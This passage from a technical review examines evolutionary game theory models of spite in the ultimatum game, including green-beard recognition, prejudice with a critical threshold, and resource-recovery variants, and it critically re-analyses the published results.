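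Rand and colleagues also look at the most common strategy, because the averages could reflect only a mix of selfishness and random noise. If selection favoured only the selfish strategy, that strategy would remain the most common even when noise spread the others widely. At intermediate selection strengths, however, the most common strategy offers more than it demands and demands more than zero. Only under very strong selection are its offer and demand both close to zero.

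### Why demanding responders survive

For weak selection, Rand and colleagues could calculate the most common strategy exactly, and it depends on the mutation rate. If mutations are very frequent, all strategies are present in nearly equal numbers, and the best strategy is the one that earns most against a random opponent. A random opponent accepts an offer of p with probability p, so a proposer earns p(1 − p) on average, which is highest at one half. A responder loses by refusing any offer. So the favoured strategy offers 1/2 and demands 0, an extreme version of the lenient strategy.

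If mutations are rare, at most two strategies meet at a time, and success depends on doing better than the rival. An accepted offer of p leaves the proposer 1 − 2p ahead, so offering p gives an average advantage of p(1 − 2p) over a random rival. Refusing all offers below q is worth q(1 − q) on average, because every refused offer would have left the responder behind. If only meetings with a random rival counted, the best strategy would offer 1/4 and demand 1/2.

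That strategy is spiteful, since its users would refuse the offer they make. It fails because a strategy also has to do well against itself when it becomes common. Two players who each offer 1/4 and demand 1/2 earn nothing from each other, while two players who share a strategy that accepts its own offers split a total of 1 in each of their two games. This loss far outweighs the advantage of spite against a random rival, which it outearns by 0.375, compared with 0.333 for the best strategy that accepts its own offers. That best strategy offers 1/3 and demands 1/3, and Rand and colleagues find that it is the most common one when mutations are rare.

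Demanding responders therefore survive because a refusal costs the proposer more than the responder, which is also why a spiteful responder can beat a selfish one in a small group. Suppose one type offers and demands 1/3 and another offers and demands 1/5. The more demanding type's offer is accepted, which gives it 2/3 and the other 1/3. The less demanding type's offer is rejected, so neither gains anything. The more demanding type comes out ahead even though it gave up 1/5 by refusing. Unlike spiteful players, demanding players also earn a full payoff among themselves.

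Between the two extremes, the most common strategy combines features of both. If Nu is above 1, where Nu is the average number of mutants per N steps, it is

p = (1 + Nu) / (4 + 2Nu) and q = 1 / (2 + Nu)

With three mutants per hundred steps in a population of 100, the most common strategy offers 0.4 and demands 0.2. More mutation raises the offer towards one half and lowers the demand towards zero. Weaker selection raises both the average offer and the average demand in the simulations.

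Rand and colleagues tested these two predicted patterns on 140 people recruited online, who played one ultimatum game for 40 cents. People who said it was unclear who in their daily life was successful, a proxy for weak selection, offered more and demanded more. People who thought first impressions were unreliable, a proxy for frequent mutation, offered more but did not demand more. Both results fit the model, but they are weak evidence for it because the effects are only modestly significant, the study is correlational, and each question only loosely measures the corresponding quantity in the model.

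### How much of this is selection

As they did with the model of Gale and colleagues, Akdeniz and van Veelen rebuilt this model and traced its high offers and demands mainly to the random mutants. In their version, a mutation raises or lowers the offer or the demand by at most 0.1.

With these small mutations, offers and demands remain low over a wider range of selection strengths, and they reach the levels seen in experiments only when selection is much weaker. Rand and colleagues had also tried small mutations and reported qualitatively similar results. The two sets of results are compatible, because offers still exceed demands and demands are still above zero in the new version, but the results differ on how much of the size of the effect comes from selection.

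Small steps also produce a visible gap between average offers and average demands at a mutation rate of 0.1 and strong selection, where random mutants leave almost none. Akdeniz and van Veelen explain that proposers gain by offering a little more than most responders demand, since a rejected offer loses them a large share. When mutants can demand anything, a slightly higher offer persuades very few more of them to accept, so proposers have little reason to make one.

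Their more general objection is that matching the human average is weak evidence for the model. Average offers and demands are 0.5 with no selection and close to 0 with very strong selection, so some selection strength in between will produce almost any average below one half. The calculation for rare mutations avoids this problem because it identifies the most common strategy, not an average. But its answer of 1/3 also assumes that a rival is equally likely to make any offer and any demand. The calculation shows that refusing can bring a relative advantage, but it is weaker evidence of how much real responders should demand.

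### Adding strategies one at a time

Zhang and Fu return to a short list of strategies and examine what each contributes. They use a condition from Tarnita and colleagues for a strategy to have more than an equal share of the population in the long run under weak selection. The condition uses a weighted sum of three scores, each comparing the strategy with an average over all strategies. The scores are the strategy's payoff against its own kind, the difference between what it earns from opponents and what they earn from it, and its payoff against everyone. Mutation, population size and population structure change only the weights.

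For the four strategies at d = 0.9, the scores are:

| Strategy | Payoff against own kind | Lead over opponents | Payoff against everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Spiteful | −0.75 | +0.40 | −0.05 |
| Lenient | +0.25 | −0.40 | +0.05 |
| Fair | +0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Spite scores well only on its lead over opponents, and it has by far the worst score against its own kind. It can have more than an equal share only when the weight on the lead is nearly twice the weight on own-kind payoffs. In a well-mixed population with rare mutations, that happens only with four or fewer players.

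The selfish and fair strategies have identical scores, so they tie in any population to which the condition applies. Zhang and Fu explain this tie by starting with these two strategies, which do equally well on their own, and adding the others in turn. Adding lenient players puts the selfish ahead, because at d = 0.9 a selfish player earns 1.4 from a lenient one while a fair player earns only 1. Adding spiteful players restores the tie, because a selfish player earns 0.1 from a spiteful one and a fair player earns 0.5. Both gaps are 0.4 here, and they are equal for every value of d.

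The effect also appears at selection strength 1. In a population of ten with rare mutations and no spiteful players, the long-run shares are 67 per cent selfish, 26 fair and 7 lenient. When spiteful players are possible, selfish and fair populations are equally common, at 40.6 per cent each. The tie is exact only under weak selection or at this population size. Fair populations are more common with five players, and selfish ones with twenty. Spite removes an advantage that selfish players get from lenient ones, but in larger populations that is not enough to make fairness more common than selfishness.

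Zhang and Fu then add three strategies based on experiments in which some people refused offers that were too generous. The first offers slightly more than half and accepts anything. The second and third refuse every unequal offer, whether low or high, but the second offers very little and the third offers exactly half. Adding the first gives selfish players the lead again, adding the second removes that lead, and adding the third puts the fair strategies ahead on average.

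The win for fairness depends somewhat on how Zhang and Fu label the strategies. They count the stingy player who refuses unequal offers as spiteful, though they acknowledge that the responder half of the strategy looks fair. They also average the two strategies in each of the fair, lenient and spiteful groups, and compare these averages with a single selfish strategy. Their result therefore means that the average fair strategy won among the strategies they chose.

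### Seven groups with migration

To study population structure, Zhang and Fu place the players in seven groups arranged in a circle. Players meet only members of their own group but compete with the whole population to reproduce. A newborn stays in its parent's group or, with some probability, moves to another. The low offer is 0.01, which corresponds to d = 0.99.

Fairness ranks first at every population size they examine. Spite never does, and its rank falls as the population grows:

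| Total population | Possible rankings, from most to least common |
|---|---|
| 20 | fair, selfish, spiteful, lenient; or fair, selfish, lenient, spiteful |
| 80 | fair, selfish, lenient, spiteful |
| 660 | fair, selfish, lenient, spiteful; or fair, lenient, selfish, spiteful |

At d = 0.99 a spiteful player beats a selfish one in any group of fewer than 100 players, so spite would have the advantage in a well-mixed population of 20 or 80 players containing only those two types. It still ranks behind selfishness at both sizes. Where two rankings are possible, the mutation and migration rates determine which one occurs. In the preprint, Zhang and Fu specify that spite ranks third at N = 20 when mutation is frequent.

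When mutation is frequent, the share of spiteful players rises steadily with the migration rate. When mutation is rare, their share also rises overall, apart from a small disturbance at a migration rate of about 1 per cent. Selfish and fair players become less common as migration increases, while lenient players become more common than they are without migration.

This is probably partly because migration weakens selection. Without migration, everyone eventually descends from members of one group and lives there, so each player plays against the whole population. Migration spreads the same players over seven groups, so each plays fewer games. Since payoffs in this model add up over all games, the differences between players shrink and every strategy moves closer to an equal share, which raises the share of spite because it ranks low. If this is right, migration only reduces how much spiteful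 players lose by refusing low offers, and doesn't make refusing more profitable.

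## Let players treat their own kind differently

Spiteful players refuse each other's offers, which is the main reason a spiteful population is easy to replace. They would not have this weakness if they accepted offers from their own kind, but to do that they would have to recognise one another, and no player in the models so far can.

### Harm aimed at players without a marker

Suppose some players carry a recognisable marker, such as a smell or a badge, and harm only players who lack it. Biologists call this a greenbeard effect, after an imaginary gene that gives its carriers a green beard and makes them treat others with green beards differently. Hamilton proposed the idea and Richard Dawkins popularised it. In *The Evolution of Spite, Recognition, and Morality* (2016), Forber and Smead use two evolutionary models to study how recognition could evolve together with harm or help.

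Let x be the share of players with the marker, and let each harmful act cost the actor c and the victim b. Under random pairing, a marked player meets an unmarked one with probability 1 − x and then pays c. An unmarked player meets a marked one with probability x and then loses b. Marked players therefore earn more if bx is larger than c(1 − x), or

x / (1 − x) > c / b

Plain spite never gains in this way under random pairing in an infinite population.

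In the ultimatum game, the counterpart is a "selective" player, who makes unfair offers to everyone but accepts them only from marked players. Two selective players earn 1 each, like two selfish players. When d = 0.9, a selective player who meets a selfish one earns 0.9 and the selfish player earns 0.1, as in the original payoff table for spite. Here c is 1 − d and b is d, so the condition becomes x/(1 − x) > (1 − d)/d, or x > 1 − d. At d = 0.9, selective players therefore need a share of more than 10 per cent to earn more than selfish ones. With a share of 5 per cent they earn 0.905 against 0.955 for the selfish, and with 20 per cent they earn 0.92 against 0.82.

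Plain spite needed the same starting share when the strongest possible negative assortment paired every spiteful player with a selfish one. The marker affects payoffs in the same way as that pairing, since all the harm falls on the other type. But selective players keep the benefit when they become common, because they earn 1 from each other. In an all-selective population, an unmarked selfish newcomer earns 0.1, a fair one 0.5 and a lenient one 0.6, so none of them can invade, though any of the three could invade an all-spiteful population with random pairing.

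In a finite population with k selective players and N − k selfish ones, the lead is

selective − selfish = [k − N(1 − d)] / (N − 1)

A lone selective mutant has exactly the same lead or deficit as a lone spiteful one, because it has no fellow to spare. The two strategies differ from the second player on. For spiteful players the lead stays constant, while for selective players it grows with their number. The table gives the chance that a single mutant takes over, for pairwise imitation at d = 0.9 and selection strength 1:

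| Population size N | Spiteful mutant among selfish players | Selective mutant among selfish players | Selfish mutant among selective players | Neutral chance 1/N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.25 | 0.34 | 0.046 | 0.20 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.004 | 0.10 |
| 20 | 0.029 | 0.13 | 0.00004 | 0.05 |
| 100 | 0.00001 | 0.030 | about 10⁻¹⁹ | 0.01 |

In a population of 100, a selective mutant's descendants are at a disadvantage until they number ten. Enough lineages grow past that point by chance that a selective mutant is three times as likely to take over as a neutral one, and about three thousand times as likely as a plain spiteful one. Once it has taken over, a selfish mutant has almost no chance of reversing the takeover. Recognition therefore removes the population-size limit that applied to plain spite, at least while selfish players are the only rivals and nobody can fake the marker.

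### Players who fake the marker

Selective players never refuse a selfish player who carries the marker. This cheat also accepts unfair offers from unmarked players, so it earns 0.1 more than a selective player in each of those meetings. The advantage shrinks as unmarked players become rare and vanishes when they die out, because selective players then have nobody to refuse. Cheats can therefore accumulate in a marked population, as lenient players do in a fair one.

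Smead and Forber examined harm directed at other types in their fluctuating populations, first without cheats. They added a conditional type to the social and spiteful types. It harms only players of other types and always identifies them correctly. With the same starting numbers and length of run as before, more than 80 per cent of the population ended up conditional in at least 89 per cent of runs, for each of the carrying capacities and costs they had tried for plain spite. Conditional players earn as much from each other as social players do, so their populations settle at the same size and avoid the extinctions that threaten spiteful populations.

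The conditional type took much longer to evolve by mutation. With a harm of 0.7, a cost of 0.1 and a carrying capacity of 200, only 2.4 per cent of populations had become mostly conditional after 10,000 generations, compared with 61.7 per cent after a million. The delay follows from the lead formula. With these values, a social population settles at about 180 individuals, and conditional players are at a disadvantage until there are at least 23 of them.

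Smead and Forber consider perfect recognition crucial, and they replaced it with signals. Before each game, both players send one of two signals, and each then decides whether to harm the other based on the signal received. This gives eight strategies, and a player who harms nobody can send either signal. Evolution can't settle on a single strategy, because when everyone sends the same signal, players who harm only senders of the other signal earn the same as players who never harm anyone. If occasional mutants send the other signal, the harmless players earn slightly more. The next table shows the average composition, in percentages, of 1,000 simulated populations over the first 100,000 generations, with a carrying capacity of 200.

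| Cost of harming | Harm nobody | Harm senders of the other signal | Harm everyone | Harm senders of their own signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 57.3 | 42.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 0.05 | 37.1 | 62.1 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 0.01 | 9.3 | 51.1 | 35.2 | 4.4 |

If payoffs made no difference, each column would hold 25 per cent. Players who harm only senders of the other signal make up more than that at every cost shown, despite the cheats. At a cost of 0.1 they are less common than the harmless players, and individual populations switch between the two. A low cost also lets indiscriminate spite persist, though it makes extinction more likely. With a cost of 0.01 and a carrying capacity of 100, all 1,000 populations died out within 100,000 generations.

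These simulations assume that players can read signals, but that ability might disappear if it brought no benefit. Forber and Smead (2016) let recognition evolve alongside behaviour in *The coevolution of recognition and social behavior*. Conditional harm allowed recognition to evolve and kept it stable, while conditional help led it to deteriorate. Their other paper on recognition concludes that some recognition abilities can evolve together with spite but not with altruism. If that is right, spite towards outsiders could help maintain the ability it depends on.

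### Prejudice in the mini-ultimatum game

Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty add recognition to the ultimatum game. They start from research on people who favour their own group and are hostile to outsiders, and note that chimpanzees show similar tendencies. In their model, each player uses one of the four usual strategies and is either prejudiced or unprejudiced, making eight strategies in all. Everyone plays everyone else, and prejudiced players can tell whether an opponent is also prejudiced. Unprejudiced players treat all opponents alike.

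The fair amount is h = 0.5 and the low amount is l = 0.1, so an unfair proposer keeps 0.9, as in the running example. Players with the two accepting strategies demand at least l, and players with the two rejecting strategies demand h. The number e measures how strong prejudice is and lies between 0 and h − l, or 0.4. Towards another prejudiced player, a prejudiced player raises a low offer from l to l + e and lowers a high demand from h to h − e. Towards an unprejudiced player, they lower a high offer from h to h − e and raise a low demand from l to l + e. All other offers and demands stay the same. At e = 0.25, this gives:

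| Prejudiced strategy | Offer to own kind | Demand from own kind | Offer to outsiders | Demand from outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.35 |
| Spiteful | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Lenient | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Fair | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 |

Two prejudiced spiteful players offer each other l + e and demand h − e, so they agree if e is at least (h − l)/2. With the model's values, this critical value is 0.2, at which both the offer and the demand are 0.3. Below it, prejudiced spiteful players refuse each other and earn nothing, like ordinary spiteful players. At or above it, they earn 1 each. At d = 0.75, the critical value would be 0.125.

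### The jump at the critical value

Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty studied the eight strategies with three methods. The first was a Moran process with mutation, in populations of 10, 20 and 100 and at selection strengths of 0.05, 0.5 and 0.95. Under the weakest selection, payoffs hardly matter, so a quarter of the players are spiteful and half are prejudiced, as expected if all eight strategies are equally common. Under stronger selection, the result depends on e. With 100 players and a selection strength of 0.95, spiteful players are almost absent at e = 0.15 and make up about half the population at e = 0.25, and nearly everyone is prejudiced.

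When Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty varied e in small steps, the share of spiteful players rose abruptly at e = 0.2. The jump is sharper and higher in larger populations, and they call it a discontinuous phase transition, the term physicists use for sudden changes such as the melting of ice. It appeared at mutation rates of 0.005, 0.01 and 0.1, but was smaller at higher rates. They attribute the lower share of spite in small populations to stronger effects of mutation and chance. A simpler explanation is that the effect of selection depends on population size multiplied by selection strength, and with ten players this product is too small to move the shares far from equality.

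They then applied the rare-mutation method, in which the population moves between states where all players are of one type, and started from a population of fair, unprejudiced players. At a selection strength of 0.95, spite again stayed close to zero at e = 0.15 and rose to at most one half at e = 0.25. The mutation rate made little difference, as the method implies when all mutations are equally likely.

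In the replicator equation, the change at 0.2 shows up in the stability of the strategies. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty checked each of them on both sides of the critical value:

| Strategy | Below the critical value | Above the critical value |
|---|---|---|
| Prejudiced selfish | ESS | weak ESS |
| Prejudiced spiteful | unstable | weak ESS |
| Prejudiced lenient | unstable | unstable |
| Prejudiced fair | weak ESS | unstable |
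| Unprejudiced selfish | ESS | ESS |
| Unprejudiced spiteful | unstable | unstable |
| Unprejudiced lenient | unstable | unstable |
| Unprejudiced fair | weak ESS | weak ESS |

Prejudiced spite thus goes from unstable to weakly stable, while the prejudiced selfish strategy loses some of its stability. The prejudiced fair strategy becomes unstable because its users now accept low offers from other prejudiced players. At e = 0.25, a prejudiced selfish newcomer offers them 0.35, keeps 0.65 and receives 0.5 in return, for a total of 1.15. Prejudiced fair players earn only 1 from each other.

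### Spiteful and selfish players who behave alike

The model's rules imply that the prejudiced spiteful and prejudiced selfish strategies are identical above the critical value. Both offer l + e to their own kind and l to outsiders, so they could differ only in their responses.

Other prejudiced players offer a prejudiced responder either l + e or h. The selfish type demands l from them and accepts both offers. The spiteful type demands h − e, which is no more than l + e once e reaches the critical value, so it accepts both too. Unprejudiced players offer either l or h. The selfish type demands l + e from them and the spiteful type demands h, so both types refuse l and accept h. The two types therefore treat any given opponent identically and earn the same payoffs in every population.

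Payoffs calculated from the same rules match all sixteen entries in the stability table. The paper notes one consequence of the equivalence, that a spiteful mutant earns exactly as much as the residents of a prejudiced selfish population. But it counts the two strategies separately throughout and treats the rise of one as the emergence of spite.

The equivalence explains why spite's share stops at one half. If selection removes every type except the prejudiced spiteful and the prejudiced selfish, it cannot favour one over the other. Mutation produces both equally often, so each has half the population on average. The paper's charts show both shares rising by nearly equal amounts as the population grows. If mutants were twice as likely to be prejudiced selfish as prejudiced spiteful, spite's long-run share under rare mutation would be a third. If the model left out the prejudiced selfish strategy,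 spite could take over nearly the whole population without any change in how players behave.

Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty report that spite declines slightly near the upper end of the range, as e approaches 0.4, and correctly explain that the payoffs of the four prejudiced strategies become equal there. Prejudiced spiteful and selfish players earn 0.4 − e more than prejudiced fair and lenient ones, whatever the mixture of the four. At e = 0.4 this difference is zero, and each of the four strategies would make up a quarter of an all-prejudiced population.

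### What changes at the critical value

When selection is strong and the population is large, the jump in spite at e = 0.2 is mostly a change in how players are classified. At e = 0.15, the most successful players are prejudiced and selfish, and they offer each other 0.25. At e = 0.25, prejudiced selfish and prejudiced spiteful players share the population and offer each other 0.35. In both cases nobody refuses an offer unless a mutant appears, and everyone earns 1. The offers rise steadily with e and do not jump at 0.2.

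Prejudiced selfish players refuse low offers from outsiders even when e is below the critical value. They demand l + e from an outsider, so they reject an offer of l whenever e is above zero. At e = 0.01, they turn down 0.10 because they demand 0.11, and lose as much as a player who insists on half. Against the four unprejudiced strategies, they earn 0.9, 0, 1.4 and 0.5, the same as the spiteful row of the original payoff table. Towards their own kind they behave like selfish players, but with somewhat better offers. This is the selective strategy from the marker model, and it has the same chances against unprejudiced selfish players as were calculated there. In a population of 100, a single prejudiced selfish mutant has a 3 per cent chance of taking over at selection strength 1.

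Selective spite therefore spreads on both sides of the critical value, but Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty count it as selfishness below 0.2 and as half selfishness, half spite above it. In the later paper with Mandal, Patra and colleagues list prejudice among the known routes to spite. Prejudice helps spite spread in the same way as any reliable marker, by letting players refuse outsiders and spare their own kind.

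Above 0.2, the strategy labelled spiteful becomes a joint favourite, but it has no clear majority and replaces the prejudiced selfish strategy only by chance. A lone prejudiced spiteful mutant among prejudiced selfish players has a 1/N chance of taking over, the same as a neutral mutant, and prejudiced selfish players can replace its strategy just as easily. In an infinite population of unprejudiced selfish players, prejudiced spiteful players must make up more than a tenth of the population before their share starts to grow.

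Some real changes also occur at 0.2. Below it, a prejudiced spiteful mutant earns nothing from its own kind, and prejudiced fair players can resist unfair newcomers. In small populations, where many types survive selection, the number of prejudiced players rises at 0.2 because one more prejudiced strategy becomes successful. This second jump disappears as N grows, since nearly everyone in a large population is already prejudiced below 0.2.

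The change is sudden only because everyone has the same e. If the proposer's prejudice is e₁ and the responder's is e₂, a low offer between two prejudiced players satisfies a high demand when e₁ + e₂ is at least h − l. If people were prejudiced to different degrees, some pairs would agree and others would not, and spiteful players would gradually become more successful as average prejudice rose. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty compare the sudden change to a tipping point and suggest that strong prejudice could trigger antisocial behaviour in real societies without warning. The model gives little support for that, since its players are no more antisocial just above the critical value than just below it.

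### Runs that the replicator count leaves out

To estimate how often spite wins in an infinite population, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty ran the replicator equation from a grid of starting mixtures in which each strategy's share was a multiple of 0.05. They counted only the runs that ended with a single strategy, which were 75 per cent of runs below the critical value and 42 per cent above it. They report that spite won almost none of the counted runs below the critical value and a substantial share above it, in line with the Moran process.

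The equivalence of the two strategies accounts for much of the drop from 75 to 42 per cent. Under the replicator equation, two strategies with identical payoffs always keep the same ratio. Above 0.2, a run that starts with both prejudiced selfish and prejudiced spiteful players therefore either keeps both or loses both. If they win, the run ends in a mixture of the two and is not counted. A run can end all spiteful only if it starts with no prejudiced selfish players.

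On a grid of this kind that includes its edges, about 54 per cent of the starting points contain both prejudiced spiteful and prejudiced selfish players. Another 20 per cent contain prejudiced spiteful players without prejudiced selfish ones, and the prejudiced spiteful strategy can win outright only from these points. The reported spiteful share therefore depends on how many points the grid has along its edges. A random draw from the interior, like the one Forber and Smead used, would give no all-spiteful endings above the critical value, even though selective players would be common. The match between the replicator runs and the Moran process is weaker evidence than it looks, because the two methods produce an even split for different reasons.

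### Population size and very strong selection

Plain spite gains an advantage in small populations because nobody plays against themselves. In the rare-mutation runs, Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty preserve this effect by averaging payoffs over the N − 1 other players. But their fitness formula for the Moran process appears to also count a player's meeting with themselves. With that formula, a spiteful player among selfish ones is behind by 0.1 at every population size, so plain spite loses its advantage in small populations.

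This matters little for the jump, because a selective player who plays against themselves earns 1, as a selfish player does. Including self-play changes the lead from [k − N(1 − d)]/(N − 1) to [k − N(1 − d)]/N, which has the same sign for every k and N. The Moran runs therefore still give a fair picture of prejudiced players, although they cannot show how small populations help unprejudiced spite. At d = 0.9 this limitation matters little, since unprejudiced spite has no advantage over selfishness in a population of ten, the smallest the runs cover.

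In the paper's simulations, spite is also less common when the low amount l is larger, at the two higher selection strengths. A responder who refuses a larger l gives up more. By the lead formula, the number of selective players needed to get ahead is Nl, which is 10 in a population of 100 when l is 0.1 and 20 when l is 0.2.

The rare-mutation runs contain one reversal, at a selection strength of 95, where spite above the critical value is less common with 100 players than with 10 or 20. Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty attribute this to spite being only a weak ESS, which mutants invade more easily in large populations. But above 0.2 the only mutant that ties with prejudiced spite is its prejudiced selfish double, which is also a weak ESS. The two replace each other equally often, so invasion between them cannot lower the share of either.

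A more likely cause is that some large populations get stuck. If these runs, like the main ones, start from unprejudiced fair players, lenient mutants first have to replace those players by chance. After that, a single mutant of any of the four prejudiced types, or of the unprejudiced selfish type, is almost certain to take over. Prejudiced fair and prejudiced lenient players soon give way to the prejudiced selfish or spiteful type. So four of the five mutant types lead to selective players, and the fifth leads to an unprejudiced selfish population.

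With 10 players, a selective mutant in that selfish population has an even chance of taking over. With 100 players and a selection strength of 95, its chance is less than one in 10¹⁹, because its first nine descendants are at a disadvantage and strong selection magnifies even a small one. About a fifth of such runs therefore stay selfish for as long as anyone could simulate them, and the average share of spite is roughly 40 per cent instead of 50. With unlimited time, these runs would leave the selfish state and the average would return to 50 per cent.

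### Hostility without favouritism

Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty also tried one-sided prejudice, in which players are hostile to outsiders but play their original strategy with their own kind. Spite did not rise sharply at any e. They mention this without showing the data, and conclude that favouritism within the group and hostility outside it may both be essential for spite to evolve.

The equivalence argument gives another explanation for why the count of spiteful players never jumps without favouritism. However strong their prejudice, prejudiced spiteful players still offer each other l, demand h and earn nothing from one another, so they never become equivalent to the prejudiced selfish players. But hostile selfish players still refuse low offers from outsiders and accept them from each other. Selective spite can therefore spread without favouritism, but it is again counted as selfishness.

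Favouritism without hostility would give a different result. Prejudiced spiteful players would refuse low offers from outsiders, because they demand h from them under their original strategy, and above the critical value they would accept low offers from their own kind. Prejudiced selfish players would accept low offers from everyone, so they would earn 0.1 more than the spiteful players for every low offer from an outsider. Like the cheats who carry a marker, they would be recognised as members of the group but leave the refusals to others. The full model rules out this cheating by assumption. Hostility makes every prejudiced player refuse outsiders' low offers, and none of the eight strategies lets a player pass as prejudiced while accepting them.

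## Let the surroundings change

In the model of Patra, Zephania and Chakraborty, prejudiced players divide the same sum in every game, whatever they did in the game before. Patra, Mandal and Chakraborty make the sum depend on earlier deals. In their model, an offerer owns a renewable resource, and an accepter has the skill to harvest it and wants a share in return. The resource shrinks when they agree and harvest it, but can recover when the accepter refuses and they leave it alone for that round.

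The game is still the mini-ultimatum game, with two changes. Offerers and accepters form separate populations, as in the model of Gale and colleagues, so nobody plays both roles. The same two players meet repeatedly, and after each round they play another with probability v.

### A resource that recovers after refusals

The resource is either rich or poor. Players divide a sum of 1 when it is rich and a smaller sum z when it is poor. The offerer offers either half of the sum or 5 per cent of it, so the unfair demand d is 0.95. Patra and colleagues compare a slow-growing resource with a fast-growing one:

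| Resource now | Result of the round | Next round, slow growth | Next round, fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rich | agreement | poor | poor |
| Rich | refusal | rich | rich |
| Poor | agreement | poor | rich |
| Poor | refusal | rich | rich |

In each state a player follows one of four rules: always go high, always go low, copy the other side's latest move, or do the opposite. The offerer reacts to the accepter's previous demand, and the accepter reacts to the offer just made. With two states, each role has 16 strategies, which makes 256 possible pairs.

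Patra and colleagues illustrate the slow resource with an offerer who always offers 5 per cent when the resource is poor and copies the accepter's last demand when it is rich. The accepter demands half when the resource is rich, and does the opposite of the offerer when it is poor. The game starts with a poor resource:

1. The offerer offers 5 per cent, the accepter demands half, and both get nothing.
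2. The refusal has let the resource recover. The offerer now copies the accepter's demand and offers half, so each player earns 0.5.
3. The harvest has left the resource poor, and the offerer goes back to offering 5 per cent.

The pair alternates between refusals and fair deals for as long as the game lasts.

### What a refusal earns

Patra and colleagues call these refused rounds spiteful, a label that doesn't account for their later effects. In a long game, each player in the example earns 0.25 per round on average. An accepter who took the low offers would earn 0.05z per round, because the slow resource never recovers while players keep agreeing. Since z is below 1, the accepter earns more than five times as much by refusing.

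The offerer would earn 0.95z per round if the accepter took the low offers, so refusals harm the offerer only if z is above about 0.26. Harmful refusals are selfish in the classification of Foster and colleagues. If z is lower, both sides gain from the refusals, so neither case is spite in Hamilton's sense.

The low offer can also be worth making, even though the accepter refuses it. If the offerer offered half of the poor sum instead, the pair would agree every round, and each would earn 0.5z. Alternating between refusals and fair deals earns more if

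z < v / (1 + v)

The limit is 0.50 at v = 0.99, 0.33 at v = 0.5 and 0.09 at v = 0.1. When a poor resource yields little and the game is likely to continue, a low offer and its refusal together let the resource recover, like leaving a field fallow.

This advantage does not depend on chance. Suppose that all offers are low and accepters take them all. An accepter who switches to refusing only when the resource is poor earns 0.05 every second round instead of 0.05z every round, and so gains under the same condition on z. A replicator equation for two infinite populations, with payoffs averaged over the repeated game, would therefore also favour refusing when the resource is poor.

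### Slow and fast resources in the simulations

Patra and colleagues used populations of 10 to 100 offerers and an equal number of accepters, with a selection strength of 0.5 and a mutation rate of 0.01. They varied v from 0.1 to 0.99. They used the rare-mutation method, extended so that mutants can appear in both populations at once. Each run started with offerers making low offers and accepters taking them, and lasted 100,000 generations.

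With the fast resource, fair deals were common at every population size and every v, and refusals were rarer. With the slow resource, the outcome depended on population size. In small populations, chance hid most of the effect of payoffs, so changing v made little difference. In large populations, refusals became more common as v rose, peaked at intermediate values and then declined slightly, while fair deals became less common and then recovered slightly. The longer games lasted, the more often the resource was rich.

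Patra and colleagues attribute the richer resource to the extra refusals. For the slow resource, this follows from the rule that the resource is rich exactly when the previous round ended in a refusal, which makes the share of rich rounds v times the share of refusals. The simulations are more informative about how often selection favours the full cycle, in which pairs make fair deals when the resource is rich and refuse when it is poor. With 100 players in each population and v = 0.99, such pairs made up about a quarter of the long-run distribution. Under the model's rules, 12 of the 256 pairs behave this way, so chance alone would give them about 5 per cent. Selection clearly favours the cycle, but other pairs still make up about three quarters of the distribution.

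A better explanation for the fair deals over the fast resource is that a poor resource recovers whether or not the players agree, so they no longer need to refuse a deal to restore it. Patra and colleagues instead argue that players mostly meet when the resource is rich, which makes the game much like ordinary repeated play. But a deal over a rich resource leaves it poor for the next round, so a pair that always agrees spends about half of a long game with a poor resource.

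Repetition can support fair offers without any resource. *Overcoming unfairness via repeated interactions in mini-ultimatum game* keeps the sum constant and has both sides move at the same time. If an offerer copies the accepter's last demand, an accepter who settles for less gets low offers from then on. In short games, fair offers are stable when both sides copy each other. In longer games, the accepter has to demand half unconditionally, because an accepter who copies gives in after one round. An unfair offerer then loses 0.5 once and earns 0.95 in each later round, which is more overall than fair offers earn if v is above about 0.53. The stability analysis assumes infinite populations, so these fair offers don't depend on chance or population structure.

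### When spite changes the size of the population

In Smead and Forber's model of fluctuating populations, spiteful players lower the birth rate, and the smaller population then makes spite more advantageous. Their game, which Skyrms (2009) calls Prisoner's Delight, is simpler than the ultimatum game. In Skyrms's example, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator gets 1 and the defector gets 2, so cooperating is better whatever the partner does. The game has no fair offers, so it cannot show whether spite supports fairness.

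Their conditional players, who harm only other types, do not depend on small populations. Smead and Forber point out that conditional harm is evolutionarily stable whether players meet their own type more or less often than by chance. Conditional harm is the only stable strategy in the game if negative assortment exceeds c/b, the cost of harming divided by the harm done. Conditional players would therefore persist under a replicator equation once they were common.

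Population size made little difference to the success of conditional players in simulations with a smaller harm of 0.3 and a cost of 0.1. At these values, plain spite would be advantageous only in populations of fewer than four. With a carrying capacity of 400, a social population settles at about 200, yet conditional players made up more than 80 per cent of the population after 100,000 generations in 79.7 per cent of runs. With a capacity of 50, they did so in 74.5 per cent of runs.

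The starting populations help explain this success. At these values, conditional players earn more than social ones once they make up more than a quarter of the two types combined. Each run began with one to ten players of each type, so conditional players often started above that level.

Chance matters more when players have to rely on signals. Under the replicator equation, everyone ends up sending the same signal, and steady mutation then favours players who harm nobody. But in Smead and Forber's finite populations, players who harm only senders of the other signal were often the most common type for many generations, and occasionally the whole population switched to the other signal. Neither a replicator equation nor Smead and Forber's deterministic model from 2013 can produce these switches or the extinctions.

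Smead and Forber suggest that harming senders of a different signal could be an early form of punishment that enforces group membership. But their players react only to the signal, not to what anyone has done, so the model covers at most the first step toward punishment.

### Partners chosen by experience

The pattern of contacts can also change with play. In *Spite is contagious in dynamic networks*, Fulker, Forber and colleagues (2021) let players learn whom to visit. They use Prisoner's Delight with b + c = 1, which gives the same payoffs that selfish and spiteful players get in the ultimatum game when d = b.

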